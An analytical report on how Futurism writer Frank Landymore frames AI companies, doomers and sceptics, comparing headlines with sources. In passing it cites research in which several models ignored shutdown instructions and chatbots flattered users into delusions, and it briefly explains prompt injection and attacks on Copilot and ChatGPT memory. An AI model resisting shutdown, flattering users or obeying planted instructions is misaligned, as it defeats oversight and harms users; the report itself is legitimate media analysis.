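# Framing and Stance in Frank Landymore's AI Reporting at Futurism

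## The reporter, the site and its headline style

Frank Landymore is a contributing writer at Futurism, a science and technology news site in New York, and artificial intelligence is one of his main subjects. His articles are short, usually taking two to four minutes to read by the site's estimate. They often report something that appeared elsewhere first, such as an executive's remark, a research paper or another outlet's story, so much of what he adds is in how he presents the material. One question is how he portrays AI companies, the people who fear AI and the people who doubt it. A harder question is how much of his style is his own and how much is typical of Futurism.

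Landymore did not start as an AI specialist. His oldest articles, on the last page of his Futurism archive, are undated, but stories about NASA losing contact with its CAPSTONE spacecraft and the Large Hadron Collider restarting place them in the early summer of 2022. They also cover a "sand battery", hunger and bad temper, cannabis and hospital visits, clouds on Mars, and General Motors' robotaxis in San Francisco. One is about AI: "Scientists Alarmed When Robot Immediately Becomes Racist and Sexist". By June 2026 the archive ran to 37 pages, with at least thirteen articles on each full page. That is more than 470 articles, so any finding about his habits based on a handful of them is provisional.

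### Futurism

Alex Klokus and Jordan Lejuwaan founded Futurism in 2017 with a grant from the Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism. Singularity University, a Californian company that runs courses on emerging technology, bought the site in 2019, and the digital media company Recurrent Ventures bought it in July 2021. All of Landymore's archive dates from after Recurrent's purchase. On the site's *About Us* page, the staff say they publish without editorial interference from the parent company. Advertising and some sales commissions pay for the site.

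The same page describes The Byte as a "flash-news column" for breaking updates and quick analysis. Two of the articles discussed below ran there. Futurism's format, whoever has the byline, usually includes a few joking words above the headline and a single line beneath it, either a quotation or another joke. In one list of recent stories, "Who could have guessed?" appears under a headline about far-right internet users losing money to an AI-generated schoolgirl. In an older list, "It's all adding up" appears under a headline about falling AI use at large companies.

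Futurism also promises readers a "gimlet-eyed perspective", and its *Editorial Standards* includes "perspective pieces" and "sensibility stories" in the core news product alongside original reporting. Its editors presumably don't want neutral copy. Under the same standards, an editor reviews every piece at least once, or a designated editor publishes it, and these editors are responsible for its accuracy. Staff try to verify claims in both their own reporting and the reporting they cite, and qualify what they cannot verify. Corrections go at the top of the text.

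The promise about cited reporting matters a lot at Futurism because the site runs so many aggregated stories, which are built mainly on another outlet's report, a paper or a public post. Aggregation is ordinary practice, and Landymore credits and links his sources. But unless someone checks the facts in an aggregated story, they are no more reliable than they were in the original.

### Terms and checks

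A frame is the choice of what a story is about, who is responsible and what matters in it. Stance is the attitude an article shows towards the people and claims it reports. The two can differ, since a writer may jeer at an executive and still take the executive's prediction seriously. House style is the set of habits in tone, format and headlines that a publication's writers share. An ironic headline is worded to show disbelief in the claim it reports or to mock it.

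"Doomer" is an informal and often mocking word for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. In this report, a sceptic is someone who doubts that AI is, or will soon be, as capable as its makers say. Doomers and sceptics both criticise AI companies, but they disagree about what AI can do. A company statement is anything an AI company or its executives say publicly, including its own safety research. Present harm is damage that people attribute to AI systems already in use.

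Four checks help to pin an article's frame and stance down:

- Where did the story come from? If another outlet had it first, some of the framing may have come with it.
- Did the writer quote the company, or ask it for comment? A line from a speech is not an answer to a reporter's question.
- Does an outside expert appear, someone with knowledge of the subject and no stake in the company?
- Which loaded words in the headline are missing from the source?

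A word that fails the last check came from someone at Futurism or at the outlet whose reporting it followed. The word may still be fair, because people rarely describe their own conduct in the most accurate terms.

### A worked example: Larry Ellison on surveillance

On 16 September 2024, The Byte ran Landymore's *Billionaire Drools That "Citizens Will Be on Their Best Behavior" Under Constant AI Surveillance*. The billionaire is Larry Ellison, cofounder of the software company Oracle, who had spoken at a meeting for financial analysts a few days earlier. Landymore credits the story to the news site Business Insider.

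*Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here*, from the technology news site 404 Media, quotes Ellison at length. He was describing products, including AI cameras that would spot anyone who did not belong on a school campus and $70 police body cameras that would never switch off. An officer could ask for two minutes' privacy in the bathroom, but the camera would keep recording, and a court could order the recording opened. Ellison then recalled the killing in Memphis, where five officers beat a man to death, and argued that this could not happen if headquarters were watching. "The police would be on their best behavior," he said. He then said the same of citizens, "because we're constantly recording and reporting everything that's going on". Returning to the police, he said the AI would raise an alarm that would reach the chief or the sheriff.

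The quotation in the headline is genuine, but Ellison said it after a parallel line about the police. Someone who saw only the headline would not guess that he was talking mostly about police misconduct. Landymore's article gives some of this context by quoting Ellison saying that every officer will be under supervision at all times. It puts that line before the one about citizens, which it introduces with "he added", but the two are in the opposite order in the remarks as 404 Media printed them. Landymore took the quotations from Business Insider, so he may not have been the one who reordered them. The missing context doesn't make Ellison look much better, because although preventing another Memphis is a better motive than the headline suggests, the bathroom camera is creepier than anything in the headline.

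"Drools" is the headline's word, not Ellison's. He was certainly keen. He called the arrangement "unimpeachable" and was selling it to investors, so "touts" or "pitches" would have been well supported. "Drools" makes a sales pitch sound like a craving. Ellison doesn't say "surveillance" either, at least in the remarks 404 Media quoted, but the word accurately describes the watching, recording, monitoring and supervision he talks about there.

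Hetzner (2024), in *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*, covered the same remarks for the business magazine Fortune. The headline uses a neutral verb, "predicts", but the article is less neutral. Hetzner opens with George Orwell's *1984* and finds Ellison's world "eerily similar" to China's social credit system. He asked Oracle for clarification and got no reply. He also doubts that constant recording makes the police behave, citing the officer who murdered George Floyd while a bystander filmed him at close range. 404 Media presents more evidence, citing academics who found no consistent effect of body cameras on police conduct, school weapon detectors that flagged notebooks, and facial recognition systems that misidentified Black men.

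Landymore opens by writing that "if it were up to Larry Ellison", all of us would soon be smiling for the camera. This presents Ellison's forecast as a wish, although the next paragraph says that Ellison "glibly predicts" it. Landymore calls Ellison "exorbitantly rich" and jokes that the surveillance will keep "the proles — excuse us, 'citizens'" in line. The joke takes Orwell's word for the lower orders and attributes it to Ellison, who said nothing of the kind. Landymore then notes, more soberly, that security cameras and body cameras are already everywhere, and that the new element would be AI watching the feeds all the time, which already happens in experiments. To support this, he links to a legal scholar's article on AI surveillance at the Paris Olympics, which is the closest the opening paragraphs come to citing an outside expert.

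That opening frames the story as a rich man's wish to control everyone else. Landymore writes with contempt for Ellison but comes close to believing in the technology, since he treats round-the-clock AI monitoring as a "dystopian development" rather than a salesman's exaggeration. Hetzner and 404 Media were more sceptical that the surveillance would deliver what Ellison promised.

### The headlines side by side

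To assess whether "Drools" is typical of Landymore or of Futurism, the comparison uses six of his AI headlines, the Ellison headline and five from late October 2025. The period covered is 2023 to 2025, but none of the six is from 2023. The five come from Futurism's list of its latest stories about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The table includes all sixteen headlines on that page, rather than a selection based on tone. Sorting them into ironic, alarmed and plain is a matter of judgement, and some are close calls.

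| Headline | Byline | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Successfully Sheds Its Roots as an Ethical Non-Profit | Landymore | Ironic |
| Bystanders Horrified by Slightly-Too-Honest AI Billboard | Landymore | Ironic |
| Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a "Survival Drive" | Landymore | Alarmed |
| Sam Altman Funding Biomedical Startup to Read Human Brain Using Sound Waves | Landymore | Plain |
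| Law School Tests Trial With Jury Made Up of ChatGPT, Grok, and Claude | Landymore | Plain |
| OpenAI's New AI Web Browser Is a Bit of a Mess | Tangermann | Ironic |
| What Tech Insiders Actually Think of AI Is Extremely Revealing | Tangermann | Ironic |
| Serious New Hack Discovered Against OpenAI's New AI Browser | Tangermann | Alarmed |
| OpenAI's New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks | Tangermann | Alarmed |
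| Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users | Tangermann | Plain |
| Bernie Sanders Calls for Breakup of OpenAI | Tangermann | Plain |
| Sam Altman Now Has the Power to "Crash the Global Economy," Financial Analyst Warns | Wilkins | Alarmed |
| OpenAI's Copyright Situation Appears to Be Putting It in Huge Danger | Wilkins | Alarmed |
| Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman | Wilkins | Alarmed |
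| OpenAI Makes Bizarre Demand of Family Whose Son Was Allegedly Killed by ChatGPT | Harrison Dupré | Alarmed |
| OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death | Harrison Dupré | Plain |

Two of Landymore's five headlines are ironic, or three of six if the Ellison headline is included. Of the eleven by Victor Tangermann, Joe Wilkins and Maggie Harrison Dupré, two are ironic and six are alarmed. Landymore's headlines are therefore more often ironic and his colleagues' more often alarmed, but a small change in the counts would erase the difference. The "Extremely Revealing" headline is a teaser, and it counts as ironic only because "Actually" hints that the insiders say something else in public. The only loaded words in the plutonium headline are "Weapons Grade". It alarms by naming Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead of the recipient, Oklo, a nuclear company linked to him and one of four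 that the government chose.

A story's subject also affects its tone. Harrison Dupré's two stories are about a teenager's suicide, which nobody at Futurism would have joked about. Landymore had more room for humor because he was writing about a mock trial with a chatbot jury and a billboard for a website whose owners brag that humans are "no longer necessary".

His colleagues' headlines can be just as ironic. Tangermann's (2025) *Husband Unconcerned as Wife Configures ChatGPT to Engage in Cuckolding Fantasy*, which also ran in The Byte, is deadpan enough for a satirical newspaper. *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* (Wilkins, 2025) covers what the press calls AI psychosis, a label rather than a diagnosis for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. "Suddenly" is a dig at the industry for noticing late, and Wilkins supports it in the article, writing that the industry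 and its investors had said little until one of their own seemed to be in trouble. The line under that headline is a quotation about suicides. Sorting the headlines into three kinds hides this mix of irony and alarm.

### Whether the manner lasted

Landymore was still using irony a year later. *Tech Leaders Kiss the Ring and Refuse to Call It "AI"* (Landymore, 2026), published on 30 October 2026, reported that large companies had adopted President Trump's new name for artificial intelligence, "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Landymore credits the story to the broadcaster CNBC, whose analysis found the term in that season's financial documents and communications from Microsoft, SpaceX, Meta, Tesla and IBM, including 85 times in one SpaceX filing. Landymore also quotes a letter by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, so at least one of the companies appears in its own words.

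The words above the headline are "Super Sycophancy" and the line below it is "(SI)gh." Landymore opens by calling the people who build chatbots more sycophantic than the chatbots. On the fourth check, the facts more or less support the mockery in "Kiss the Ring". They support "Refuse" less well, because Landymore reports only that CNBC found the companies had used the new term, and a company can write "SI" 85 times and still use "AI".

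Two weeks later, Landymore (2026) published *Palantir CEO, With a Straight Face, Warns That Wealth Tax Will Cause Mass Surveillance*, which closely resembles the Ellison article. It is about Alex Karp, who runs a software company that supplies surveillance tools to immigration agents. Karp had argued on a podcast that a wealth tax would require the state to know what everybody owns, down to the bench in a house in New Orleans, and that AI would make such an inventory possible. Landymore describes this argument in fair detail, including Karp's statement that he would accept paying more on certain conditions, then dismisses it as hypocrisy. The charge is easy to support, but Landymore never considers whether Karp might be right about what the tax would require. He wrote "proles" in 2024 and now writes "us poors", and in both articles he places himself among the people whom a billionaire is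 talking down to.

The tone of his 2026 articles varies. *We Regret to Inform You That "GatGPT" Is Exactly What It Sounds Like* (2026), on an AI tool for designing 3D-printed handguns, is written as a joke throughout. But *ChatGPT Caught Putting Signatures of Real Cartoonists on AI-Generated Comics* (2026) is nearly plain, and *Harvard Professor Warns That AI Execs Are Pushing World Toward Factory Farming of Humans* (2026) reports the historian Jill Lepore's warning without apparent mockery. The document in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026) is an essay arguing that researchers can map how AI models "think", a much less dramatic claim than the headline suggests.

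Other Futurism writers used much the same headline style. On the day of the "Kiss the Ring" article, the site also ran Tangermann's *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* (2026). The page's one-sentence summary says only that Altman thinks the idea makes no sense. Five days later the site ran Tangermann's *Panicked Sam Altman Reverses Position as Walls Close In* (2026). According to that page's summary, Altman changed his mind after the election. "Hates" and "Panicked" add a feeling that the summaries lack, as "Drools" did for Ellison. In September, the headline of Tangermann's *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab* (2026) described a researcher who had left the AI company as "Terrified". Wilkins's *Mainstream News Anchors Now Talking About the AI Bubble Bursting* (2026) exaggerates scale, referring to "anchors" in the plural though the summary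 mentions one channel, Bloomberg TV, and one pessimistic guest.

The Ellison page also has a summary of this kind, in which Ellison simply "believes" that an age of AI surveillance is coming. The headline is less sober, and it is not clear who chose it. At many publications editors write or rewrite the headlines, but Futurism does not explain how it divides the work in its standards or its account of itself. Jon Christian, the executive editor, says in his Futurism profile that he edits and assigns stories and often collaborates on pieces that carry his colleagues' bylines, but he does not mention headlines. The irony of "Drools" and "Kiss the Ring" therefore cannot be attributed to Landymore alone. The jokes inside the articles are better evidence of his voice, though under Futurism's rules an editor is answerable for those too.

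## How the articles treat what AI companies say

### CNET and "automation technology"

The Byte ran Landymore's *CNET Is Quietly Publishing Entire Articles Generated by AI* on 11 January 2023. The article is about how CNET, a technology news site rather than an AI developer, described its own use of AI. The row that followed lasted two weeks.

Landymore's lead was a tweet about CNET's AI-generated articles, posted that same Wednesday by Gael Breton, an online marketer. Pixel Envy's *Titles Owned by Red Ventures Are Publishing Articles Generated by AI* quotes the passage in which Landymore credits Breton with apparently being the first to notice them. Landymore reports that CNET had published around 73 of these articles, seemingly since November 2022, on questions such as whether to cash in a savings certificate early. The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to click on it to see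 a note saying that the article "was generated using automation technology" and that an editor had checked it. Those who didn't would probably assume that a person had written it. Chris Roush's *CNET is using AI to write stories* quotes this part at length. Landymore calls "automation technology" "a stylistic euphemism for AI". He also put questions to CNET, which did not respond.

Two of his word choices look better in hindsight. When Boing Boing (2023) picked up the story two days later, the note on CNET's author page read "assisted by an AI engine", so CNET had apparently dropped the euphemism. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, also used "quietly", the loaded word in the headline. She told staff on 20 January, "We didn't do it in secret. We did it quietly," according to *CNET pauses using AI to write stories* (Roush, 2023).

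TheWrap's *CNET Removes the Word 'Staff' From Bylines of Dozens of AI-Generated Stories* pointed out that CNET already had a disclosure about its automated articles. Landymore had quoted that disclosure and complained that it was hard to find, so the point is a fair reply to anyone who called the project secret, but not to him. The Shortcut's *CNET used AI to write articles for a year and a half* reported that CNET disclosed nothing until Futurism broke the story, which was harsher than Landymore's account and less accurate.

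CNET first responded publicly by defending the project as a test. In a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *CNET Is Experimenting With an AI Assist*, it put the number of articles at about 75, close to Landymore's count. Guglielmo shortened the byline to "CNET Money", made the disclosure more prominent and assured readers that an editor with expertise in the topic had checked every article before publication.

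Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023), by Jon Christian rather than Landymore, tested that promise on an article about compound interest that Guglielmo had herself held up as an example. Christian found three errors:

- The article told readers that $10,000 at 3 percent would earn them $10,300 in a year. It would earn $300.
- It gave the interest on a $25,000 car loan at 4 percent as a flat $1,000 a year. Borrowers normally owe interest only on what they have yet to repay, so the true figure is lower even in the first year.
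- It claimed that one-year certificates of deposit, a type of fixed-term savings account, compound only once. Christian found one bank that compounded daily and another that compounded monthly.

A finance professor confirmed the first two errors. CNET corrected all three, plus a fourth that its own staff seem to have found, and put a notice on almost every AI-written article saying it was under review. It paused the project on 20 January. Five days later, CNET had issued corrections on 41 of 77 articles, according to reporting from The Verge relayed in *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories* (Roush, 2023).

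The episode is the best argument in these articles for distrusting companies, because CNET's reassuring statement about its own checking was badly wrong. Christian showed this by doing the arithmetic. Landymore's article reported the claim that an editor had checked the articles, and objected only to the labelling. Futurism also had a stake in the matter, since it pays people to write and Christian argues openly against replacing them. That might explain why the site pursued the story so hard, but CNET still got the interest on a car loan wrong.

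### OpenAI becomes a for-profit corporation

In the CNET story, Landymore had found something that the company preferred not to advertise. The news in his *OpenAI Successfully Sheds Its Roots as an Ethical Non-Profit* came from OpenAI itself, which announced its restructuring on 28 October 2025 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI's Billion-Dollar Pivot*). Landymore therefore mostly contributed explanation and judgement.

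Landymore explains the restructuring well. OpenAI had turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that is supposed to serve the public as well as make money. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a 26 percent stake worth $130 billion. Those figures imply a total value of $500 billion, which matches the valuation he gives. Microsoft got 27 percent. Landymore also explains the "AGI clause" in the companies' old contract. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical system that outdoes people at nearly everything. If OpenAI had built one, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. Under the new terms, Microsoft keeps its access, and an independent panel has to verify any claim that AGI has arrived.

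He also gets the history right. OpenAI had first planned to put its for-profit arm in charge of everything but gave that up in May. The Associated Press reported the reversal at the time in O'Brien and Beaty's *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (2025). Wire stories can also run under headlines with informal words like "ditched", at least on Fortune's site.

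The judgement comes at the start and end of the article. The words above the headline are "Mask Off", and in the first sentence Landymore calls OpenAI "a bona fide for-profit corporation". Someone who stopped there would think the nonprofit was gone, but he reports in the fourth paragraph that it remains in control. The for-profit business wasn't new, since OpenAI had created it in 2019. In the last paragraph Landymore concedes that the nonprofit is "technically" in charge but finds it "extremely doubtful" that its role will be more than ceremonial. He adds that OpenAI's data centers are environmentally destructive and its technology psychologically damaging.

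He gives no source for any of this. Some details in his article could support an argument about the nonprofit. SoftBank, the Japanese investor, would have withheld about $10 billion if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of the year, which shows how much pressure investors could apply. He also notes that Microsoft's stake is one percentage point larger than the nonprofit's. But a bigger stake does not by itself bring control, which depends on who can appoint and remove the directors. Landymore doesn't discuss who has that power.

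Others were just as suspicious. IBTimes UK, which is not a radical outlet, described OpenAI's original goal as abandoned. Gioino (2026) later provided better evidence, reporting in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company had removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing for The Fletcher School at Tufts University, called the deletion a significant shift that had gone largely unreported. The deletion makes Landymore's doubts about OpenAI's priorities more reasonable, but it offers little evidence about whether the nonprofit can overrule the business.

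### Bad news and good news from the same company

Two of Landymore's articles about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, suggest that he doubts companies' boasts more than their admissions.

The earlier article, *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*, is based on a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI was holding back its agent for fear of prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions where an AI model will read them, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Landymore accepts this explanation at once. He writes in a photo caption that OpenAI has held off "for good reason", and in the line under the headline he wonders why other companies aren't as cautious.

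Landymore has grounds for taking the danger seriously. One security researcher had shown that Microsoft's Copilot could be tricked into revealing an organization's private data, and another had planted false memories in ChatGPT. It is less clear that this danger explains OpenAI's delay in releasing its own agent. The report came partly from OpenAI employees, some of whom were surprised by the "laissez faire" attitude of Anthropic, a competitor that had already released one. Employees whose product is late have an obvious interest in calling the delay prudent and the competitor reckless. Landymore qualifies the remark with "reportedly" but never raises the possibility that this interest influenced what they said. He does, however, end by asking whether OpenAI has given itself enough time to fix the problem.

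Landymore was much tougher on OpenAI when it had something to sell. His *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food* covers the July 2025 launch of ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI presented as a tool that could brief users on their meetings or buy the ingredients for breakfast. Landymore points out that the agent asks permission before doing anything important. He calls this safeguard "unequivocally a good thing" for safety, then uses it to show "just how untrustworthy this technology remains". The argument is sound as far as it goes, because an assistant that needs watching saves less time. An earlier Futurism article on Operator, OpenAI's previous agent, had made the same complaint while acknowledging that the product was still in its early stages.

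The headline's claim that OpenAI's agent takes an hour to order food comes from Isa Fulford, the project's research lead, who told Wired that an order of cupcakes took "almost an hour" but that this was still easier than doing it herself. Landymore quotes both remarks, but the headline generalizes from the one slow order and omits the second remark. The headline's stadium in the ocean comes from OpenAI's own launch video, in which the agent's map of baseball stadiums included a stop in the Gulf of Mexico. Readers can check this in the video, but they can't check Landymore's suggestion that the presenters were reluctant to examine the agent's work "probably for good reason", because it is a guess about what the presenters were thinking.

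Landymore seems to accept a company's bad news more readily than its good news, although two articles about one company's agents aren't enough to establish a habit. According to one headline in the Futurism list from October 2025, a research paper found that AI systems are developing a "survival drive". According to the summary beneath it, several top models ignored instructions to shut down, which is worrying but a smaller claim. Because the research covers several models, the headline is only weak evidence of whether he believes any one company.

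An undated Landymore headline in another Futurism list is closer to a forecast. It reports Altman's remark that OpenAI might face a "Very Strange Decision" if it ever built superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The headline includes Altman's "if" and has no joke. Tangermann's headline, listed just above it, is "Sam Altman Seems to Imply That OpenAI Is Building God". Noor Al-Sibai, also at Futurism, responded to Altman's talk of a "few thousand days" by asking whether he was "getting high on his own supply". Landymore appears to have been gentler with Altman than his colleagues were, and gentler than he was with Larry Ellison, though this evidence is slim.

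Another Futurism writer, Al-Sibai, shows the same preference for bad news. In her article on GPT-4.5, she accepts OpenAI's figure that the model made things up on 37 percent of the questions in the company's own factual test, but rejects OpenAI's attempt to present this as a good result.

There is a decent reason for treating companies' admissions differently from their praise for their own products. A company that admits its agent is slow or its model unreliable usually loses sales, so it has little motive to invent the flaw, whereas praise carries no such risk. This reasoning applies to Fulford's cupcakes and the 37 percent figure, but less well to OpenAI's delay, because that admission also made OpenAI look more responsible than Anthropic. Applying the reasoning consistently would mean asking how each statement benefits the company, and Landymore asks this mainly about cheerful statements.

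### Mockery and evidence

The objection to this mocking tone is that it can take the place of evidence. A reader who already dislikes OpenAI will enjoy "Mask Off" and may not notice that nobody has shown that the nonprofit is powerless.

Some of the articles joke more than others. The CNET report has few jokes and a lot of detail, and it plays the story down, remarking that 73 articles is "not a whole lot for a site that big". MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected* later put the final count of 77 at 1 percent of CNET's content. The ChatGPT Agent article jokes constantly, but mostly about things OpenAI showed or said. The weakest part is the end of the restructuring article, where the tone is most certain but the claims are unsourced. A sentence from someone who studies nonprofit governance would have been more informative than the whole last paragraph.

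Landymore also seems to have stopped asking companies for comment. He contacted CNET and reported that it didn't reply, but none of the three OpenAI articles mentions a request. OpenAI could have answered a specific question, such as what the nonprofit would be able to veto, though its announcements were already public and it might well have sent a useless statement.

### Rare books and robot bosses

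Landymore returned to undisclosed conduct on 25 July 2026 in *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models* (2026). According to the rest of the headline, the companies are destroying the books "at Incredible Scale". The page's summary describes them as obtaining the books "quietly", the same adverb used in the CNET headline three years earlier. The story follows a 404 Media report that the trade had grown enough for established booksellers to court AI companies. One seller, ISBNdb, advertised old books as the "world's best AI training data", free of the machine-written text that now fills the internet.

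Landymore's contempt is plain from the start. He writes that books are "fodder" to AI companies, and that Anthropic was "literally ripping off authors' books" when it cut out the pages with a hydraulic machine and scanned them. The pun accuses the company of theft, but he also explains why a judge found otherwise. The first-sale doctrine lets buyers do as they like with books they own, and the judge held that turning paper copies into digital ones, without distributing new copies, was "transformative" and so fair use. Landymore is not only trying to make the company look bad, because he distinguishes this scanning from Anthropic's use of pirated books, over which it paid authors $1.5 billion to settle.

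The headline is worded less carefully. The books in the lawsuit were used copies that Anthropic could buy cheaply from resellers. That supports "destroying" and probably the scale, but not "antique", and certainly not the summary's "exceedingly rare". Both descriptions need evidence from outside the court case.

Six weeks later, Landymore wrote about a product claim he liked. *New AI Designed to Replace CEOs* (2026) discusses a TechRadar story about software engineers who say their bosses fired them because of AI. The engineers responded by building OpenExecutive, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models and has eight AI agents that act as senior managers and together make up a chief executive. They credit it with "Harvard MBA-level knowledge". Landymore suggests that they may be joking, then makes his own joke about Harvard MBAs.

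Landymore doesn't report any task that OpenExecutive completed or failed, although he tells sceptical readers that the code is public and they can try it. He made no such allowance for OpenAI's map of baseball stadiums. He says OpenExecutive will "probably not" make chief executives obsolete. A few lines later he writes as if it already does the job better than they can, but he labels this the executives' own "specious logic", turned back on them. He uses OpenExecutive mainly to criticise bosses who replace staff with software.

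Both 2026 articles fit the earlier pattern, and the second shows that Landymore's distrust depends on who is speaking as well as on whether the news is good or bad. He was friendlier to fired engineers with an unproven product than to a company worth half a trillion dollars, and he openly took the engineers' side with the line "Take that" under the headline.

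## How the articles treat warnings, present harms and doubts

Doomers and sceptics can't both be right about AI, and other critics of the companies worry mainly about the people chatbots are hurting now. A writer who dislikes the companies could easily agree with whichever critic he is covering, so these stories are a better test of Landymore's own views than his jokes about Sam Altman. Five of his articles cover these subjects: two on the end of humanity, one on AI psychosis and two on whether current methods can produce human-level AI. Four are from 2025, and the undated one on AI psychosis appears to be from late that year, so they are not evidence of what he thought in 2023 or 2024.

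### Warnings of extinction and loss of control

Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since. Landymore's *Godfather of AI Predicts Total Breakdown of Society*, from 26 November 2025, covers Hinton's public conversation with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University. Landymore opens by mocking Hinton, writing that he "never misses an opportunity to issue foreboding proclamations", and adds that Hinton's forecasts leave little room for "human contrivances like optimism".

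He then gives Hinton's argument in some detail, using quotations from Business Insider. Hinton argued that earlier technologies created new kinds of work, but if AI becomes as smart as people, it could do the new jobs too. He said the billionaires behind AI hadn't thought through who would buy their products if workers had no wages. Landymore mentions extinction in one sentence, which recalls an earlier remark that it wouldn't be "inconceivable". The phrase "Total Breakdown of Society" comes from the headline, while the serious harms Hinton is quoted as predicting are mass unemployment and easier wars.

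Landymore names no one who disagrees with Hinton, so he argues the other side himself. Hinton claimed that models like GPT-5 "know thousands of times more than us already". Landymore replies that "many experts would disagree" that a model actually knows what it is talking about. He also points out that attempts to replace workers with AI agents have often "failed embarrassingly", even in customer support. Those failures are a relevant objection to predictions of layoffs within months, but Hinton's argument is about what would happen if AI systems became much better.

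Landymore then returns to Hinton's side, warning that "your overlords" may find a way to "screw you over anyway". He ends with Hinton's prediction that robot soldiers would make it easier for rich countries to invade small ones, because there would be no dead soldiers to cause trouble at home. The article gives Hinton's example as "Granada", a city in Spain, but he presumably meant Grenada.

A month earlier, Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* had summarised a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price about people who expect something similar and don't mind. Price calls them "cheerful apocalyptics". One is Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, who told Price that if humans were holding the universe back, their replacement "would be OK". Another is Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur who wants the technology to produce a "worthy successor"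 to humankind. Landymore also suggests that Google cofounder Larry Page may be one, based on a guest's memory of what Page said at a birthday party in 2015. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told the Journal that few people hold this belief but that they are very influential.

"Secretly" is wrong, since Sutton and Faggella said this to a national newspaper. "Hoping" may suit Faggella, but Landymore says in his first paragraph only that these people are "pretty okay with" the prospect. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price calls Page and others "untroubled". Landymore also concedes that Sutton isn't running a big technology company, which weakens "Top AI Industry Figures".

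Landymore is again the only opponent. He objects that the cheerful apocalyptics call humanity expendable while giving it an important cosmic role as a stepping stone. These claims don't really contradict each other, because something can be necessary at one stage and expendable afterwards. His next question, why anyone should have a duty to build the successor, is much better. Price reports part of the cheerful apocalyptics' answer, which Landymore leaves out. They believe that silicon and biology are just different materials that can support consciousness, and that a digital mind is worth no less than a human one. A reader needs that premise to understand why an intelligent person might hold the view, or to see where to attack it.

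Near the end, Landymore compares the whole discussion to arguing about a "favorite fantasy or sci-fi world". He says it has no meaningful effect on the present, and finds this "rather convenient" for an industry that is damaging the environment, entrenching surveillance and driving some users "off the deep end". In the next sentence he says readers should be alarmed that such ideas have a foothold in the AI world. He doesn't reconcile these two claims, though he could have done so by returning to Lanier's point about influence.

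Landymore is not Futurism's main writer on doom. Of the eight articles in Futurism's list of stories about superintelligence, Noor Al-Sibai wrote seven and Maggie Harrison Dupré wrote one. His colleagues can also be ruder about doomers. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, about researchers who expect AI to kill everyone before they retire, appears under the words "AI Death Cult". But Futurism's *Godfather of AI Says We’re Barreling Straight Toward Human Extinction* reports the warnings of Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, with hardly a joke, and includes his argument that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. The site seems to have no fixed policy of mocking or respecting people who fear extinction, so the jab at Hinton may well be Landymore's own.

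### Reports of AI psychosis

Dupré did much of Futurism's reporting on AI psychosis. She has three of the six bylines on one page of Futurism's stories about it, including the one on users who were jailed or committed to psychiatric care. Landymore, Al-Sibai and Joe Wilkins have one each. Landymore's is about ChatGPT encouraging a bloody ritual for Molech, a demon of child sacrifice.

Landymore discusses the condition itself in *Psychologist Says AI Is Causing Never-Before-Seen Types of Mental Disorder*. The psychologist, Derrick Hull, who had spoken to Rolling Stone, predicted that "in the years ahead there will be new categories of disorders". Futurism printed this prediction directly under the headline, which wrongly has him saying that AI is already causing new disorders.

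Hull mainly argued that "AI delusions" would be a better name, because psychosis also covers hallucinations and other symptoms, which he hadn't seen in the reported cases. He described a man who believed, after long conversations with ChatGPT, that he had founded a field of "temporal" mathematics. The man showed his theory to Google's Gemini and read in its reply that the work was an example of how language models produce convincing falsehoods. He lost his certainty at once. Hull said that people with schizophrenia don't recover their insight that fast.

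Landymore tells readers that Hull is helping to build a therapy chatbot that is supposed to challenge its users. He doesn't point out that this gives Hull a commercial interest in the diagnosis, because a less flattering chatbot looks like a good product if flattering ones make people ill. He includes no reply to Hull from an AI company or from a psychiatrist who thinks "psychosis" is the right word.

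For support, Landymore cites researchers at King's College London, who found delusions in more than a dozen cases but no sign of hallucinations or disordered thought. He calls their work a study, but according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), it was a perspective article that had not yet been peer reviewed, and its 17 cases came from news articles published between April and June 2025. Landymore mentions neither fact. The source of the cases matters a lot because reporters don't carry out psychiatric examinations, so a news story that mentions no hallucinations is poor evidence that the person had none. Using the paper to confirm what the press had found is also somewhat circular. Wilkins wrote in July 2025 that Futurism and other technology outlets had been covering these breakdowns for months.

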